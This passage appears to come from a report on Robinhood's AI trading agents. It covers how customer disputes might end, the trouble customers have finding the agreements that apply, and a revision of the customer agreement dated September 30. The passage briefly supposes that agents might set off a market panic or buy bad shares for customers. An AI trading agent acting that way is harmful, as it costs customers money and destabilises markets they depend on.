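Robinhood's published record doesn't yet contain much evidence of how disputes will end. Roberts discusses how agents might cause a market panic but reports no actual incident. Individual losses might not attract attention anyway, because a customer whose agent buys a bad share may blame the market or their own instructions.

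Customers may also have trouble finding the terms that apply. In early November, Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* listed agreements for its Cortex assistant and Legend trading platform, but none whose title mentioned trading agents. Robinhood had revised its general customer agreement on September 30, just as it was releasing its own agents, so a customer should read that agreement before depositing the $2,000.
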